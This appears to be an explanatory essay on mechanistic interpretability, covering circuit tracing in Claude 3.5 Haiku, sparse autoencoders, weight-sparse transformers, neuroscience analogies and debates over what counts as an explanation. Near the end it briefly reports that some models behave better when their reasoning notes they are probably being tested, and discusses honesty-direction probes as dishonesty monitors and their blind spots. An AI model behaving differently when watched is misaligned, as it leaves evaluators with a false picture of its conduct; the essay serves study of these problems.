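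At four bytes each, 50,000 parameters take up 200 kilobytes, while the description takes up less than one kilobyte. The description can't fully replace the weights, because anyone setting them by hand also has to know how to build a stripe detector. But the example weakens the argument that a short explanation would let engineers build a much smaller model, because the hand-built circuit had the same structure as the original. A network may need many weights to carry out a simple procedure, for instance because it repeats the same detector for every angle.

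Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably still right about whole models. If a language model had a million behaviours and each had an account of a hundred words, the accounts would fill about a thousand long books. An inspector interested in one behaviour needs only one of those accounts, if it exists and she can find it.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known accounts of behaviours in a commercial language model come from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's MLP blocks do using features, only a few of which are active at once. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.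 It reads the activity at one layer and predicts its effects on all the later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually reconstructs the activity at one place in a network.

The researchers then put the features in place of the MLP blocks, which gives what they call a replacement model. For each prompt they copy the attention patterns from the original model, which determine where each head takes its information from, and add a correction for whatever the features get wrong. With these held fixed, the input to a feature t is, apart from a constant,

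hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s (or of an input word or a correction) and wₛₜ is the strength of its direct connection to t. Each term is the contribution of s to t. The researchers draw the contributions as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph, delete the unimportant ones, label the features according to the texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

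One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The second procedure requires fewer stored entries. A table that directly answers ten questions about the state containing each of 300 cities needs 3,000 entries. Using the state as an intermediate step reduces this to 800, with 300 entries linking cities to states and 500 linking the 50 states to the answers.

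In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then tested the resulting diagram on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

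In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state's features for another's. They first ran the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California where the Texas ones had been. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features were only a by-product of reading about Dallas, this change should not have produced California's capital. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not an American state.

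This is a short account of a procedure (find the state, then find its capital), though it leaves out the long list of where each city is. It is incomplete even for this prompt, because the graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. This is a stronger intervention than removing them, and may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

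The method can also reveal planning, which people might not expect from a system trained to predict one word at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the next line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the next line's last word, but only if the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

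Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. They say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the model's behaviour has a short account. It may be too low, because the method takes attention patterns as given and so can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, or too high, because researchers can be satisfied by a plausible story that is wrong.

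### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a simple baseline, a probe that adds up the activity of all the neurons with a learned weight for each. Like the polygenic score for height, such a probe can combine thousands of weak signals, including ones that an autoencoder discards because it can't express them with a few features.

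The result is evidence against harmful intent being represented by a single feature. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a probe could detect harmful requests perfectly without explaining how the model responds to them.

Attempts to build circuits out of such features test that more directly. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed an algorithm that estimates, from the slope of each feature's effect on the next, which features led to a prediction. A small project later rebuilt this algorithm for GPT-2 and tried to explain five predictions with it. The most influential feature matched GPT-2's top prediction in only two cases, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after the opening of Hamlet's famous speech. For a line from a song, the most influential feature was one for computer code. Even in the two good cases, the features that fed into the most influential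 one either had no clear meaning or seemed unrelated to the prediction.

A failure on only five prompts is weak evidence by itself. The team suspected that training a separate autoencoder for each place in the network caused it, and that features covering several layers, as in Anthropic's method, would do better.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests Anthropic's method on GPT-2. It uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out how GPT-2 completes such sentences in 2023. They found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

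Goodfire found features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, including one that also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But these features did not match the earlier account well. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favours large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of when the war began, so it favours 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affects the prediction only if the war began between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire suspects that there are many similar features for other ranges. If each covered nine starting years, about eleven would cover the century.

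Hanna and colleagues' account is a single rule, while Goodfire's would be a list of special cases. Both may be partly true of GPT-2, because Goodfire chose its features from one prompt and Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. But if researchers can get either a rule or a list from the same network, the length of an account depends partly on their method.

### Networks trained to have few connections

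In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, rather than looking for simple circuits in an ordinary model. After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains.

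The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, a second program learns which parts it can switch off, by making

task error + k × number of parts kept

as small as possible, where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. Switching a part off means fixing it at its average activity, so that it no longer responds to the prompt. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

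A sparse model and an ordinary one predicted code equally well overall, but at any given task error, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only these circuits severely damaged performance, which showed that they were necessary for the tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the quoted text should end. The model then produces the matching mark. At the average ratio of 16 to 1, an ordinary network might use about 150 connections for the same job, which would be much harder to follow.

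A second circuit, for closing lists, is more useful for testing the argument about rare cases. In Python, a list begins and ends with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets in a row. The model has a detector for opening brackets, and an attention head averages its output over all the preceding symbols. If the average is high enough, the model produces two closing brackets. The signal is thus roughly proportional to

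number of opening brackets / number of symbols so far

and this is a flawed way to count. Two brackets among 20 symbols give 0.1, but two among 80 give only 0.025. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also predicted that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would lead it to close a simple list twice, and that worked too. In both cases the account identified failures that a summary of the model's usual behaviour would have left out. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a rule of thumb loses the rare cases, but a short description of a mechanism can sometimes be used to predict them.

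These examples are favourable, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 parts with more than a thousand connections to the rest of the network. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, makes its predictions worse. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of equal capability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

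Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that convert its activity into that of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. It therefore probably has a similar signal, even if that signal is spread over many more neurons. A similar test on another task worked less well. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

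### From a part that matters to its role

Suppressing the Texas features changed Claude's answer, so the answer depends on those features. Hu and colleagues argue that getting from such a finding to a mechanism takes several more steps. Most of their examples come from neuroscience.

Researchers first have to treat their choice of what kind of part to study as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, they can still tell what task an animal is doing after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. Researchers then have to check whether the system uses the information they find in it. Much of the human visual system carries signals about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of these signals predict how the person will classify it. Similarly, a probe of a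 language model may read a grammatical property from activity that has no effect on the output.

Interventions can establish that a part has an effect but mislead about its role. For example, a zebra finch's song recovers after permanent damage to a brain area that seems essential when experimenters silence it suddenly. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that normally receive signals from the area. Once these circuits recover, they can produce the song without it, so the sudden silencing exaggerated the area's role.

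In a language model, ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, because later components partly make up for the missing one. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later component adds 1. If the later component adds 3 when the head is missing, the total falls only from 4 to 3. A researcher who measures the total would conclude that the head contributes 1 point, although it normally contributes 3. She can measure the normal contribution by keeping the later component at its normal value while she disables the head. The 1-point drop is still the correct figure for predicting the effect of removing the head permanently.

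This self-repair varies between inputs, so a single average may be wrong for most prompts. It also weakens another argument of Hendrycks and Hiscott. They point out that models often behave much the same when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that studying single components reveals little. Removing a part may have little effect because the part does little or because other parts compensate, and only further experiments can distinguish these explanations.

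Before a mouse makes a learned movement, neurons on both sides of one part of its brain become active in a way that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. Together, the two experiments suggest that each side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have established alone. Disabling pairs of components in a language model could reveal components that support each other in this way, though a large model has far too many pairs to test them all.

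Lastly, Hu and colleagues want researchers to check which parts of an explanation stay the same in other networks. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carried it out. A short account of the algorithm could then remain true of a model's successor, although the list of components would be out of date.

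### What counts as an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the wider software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must follow the chain of causes from input to output without gaps, and it must be possible to prove it wrong.

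A good explanation should also be *explanatorily faithful*, which means its intermediate steps match the network's at every layer. If a device uses one of the two formulas for XOR, an explanation that describes the other is false, even though it gives the right answer for every input. The circuits on the interpretability benchmark got their scores mainly by reproducing outputs, while the swap of Texas for California tested an intermediate step.

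Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single ideal explanation that other explanations should match. This is hard to reconcile with the small networks for which several incompatible explanations passed every test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do allow the level of detail to vary with the purpose, since roughly steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing its safety.

Their conditions also exclude a lot. When a language model uses tools or works with copies of itself, its behaviour may depend on the whole arrangement, which an explanation of the network alone would not cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field depends on an unproved assumption, which they call Explanatory Optimism, and they offer no argument for it. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. The assumption is false if models rely heavily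 on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms.

Kästner and Crook are more confident, and recommend that researchers study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, finding the parts that carry them out, and putting the parts back together to see whether they work. They reject the objection that large models are too complex, because the same patterns recur many times within a network and useful explanations need not go down to every parameter. Biologists have not fully explained brains either, but Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know every weight of a network and can do any experiment on it.

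These are advantages over the roundworm, whose connection strengths nobody knows. But they do not remove degeneracy or self-repair, and in the microprocessor study, standard methods applied one after another did not explain the chip even with perfect access. Kästner and Crook's best answer to this problem is the curve circuit, where researchers combined several methods, tested a rival explanation and then built a working copy. Nobody has done as much for a complex behaviour in a large language model.

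### Whether anyone needs one

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should not demand more understanding of AI than they do of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on trials. Similarly, people trust surgeons and pilots without knowing what their neurons are doing.

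This is a good argument for using a well-tested system to read X-rays. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model, because a trial shows only how a system behaves in conditions like those tested. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike a drug, a language model can also respond to signs that it is in a trial. Developers have found that some models behave better when their written reasoning mentions that they are probably being tested.

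Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Knowing about these neurons gave the researchers a reason to try labelling an apple, though anyone could have discovered the mistake that way without knowing about them.

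Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to look inside models, but at a higher level. They favour *representation engineering*, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's average activity while it gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, and subtracts one from the other:

v = average activity when honest − average activity when dishonest

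Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity should then make it more honest. Measuring how far its activity lies in the direction of v gives a rough warning of dishonesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they and others have used such methods to make models more honest and harder to manipulate, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

So a researcher can change a behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. But v depends on the examples used to find it. If the dishonest examples are all simple lies about facts, v may miss a misleading answer in which every sentence is true. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare their approach with meteorology. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, and climate scientists build hierarchies of models to connect their simple descriptions with the detailed ones, but nobody has comparable laws for patterns such as v.

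Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had long worked on reverse engineering networks. In December 2025 he and his colleagues announced that they had turned to more practical aims. They now start from a specific problem, such as explaining why a model did something alarming, and try the simplest method first, even if that only means reading the model's written reasoning or asking it more questions. They measure progress on tasks where they can check whether the method worked. Under this policy, they would use the plain probe to detect harmful requests, and would look for a circuit only if the probe failed or they needed to know what causes the model's response.
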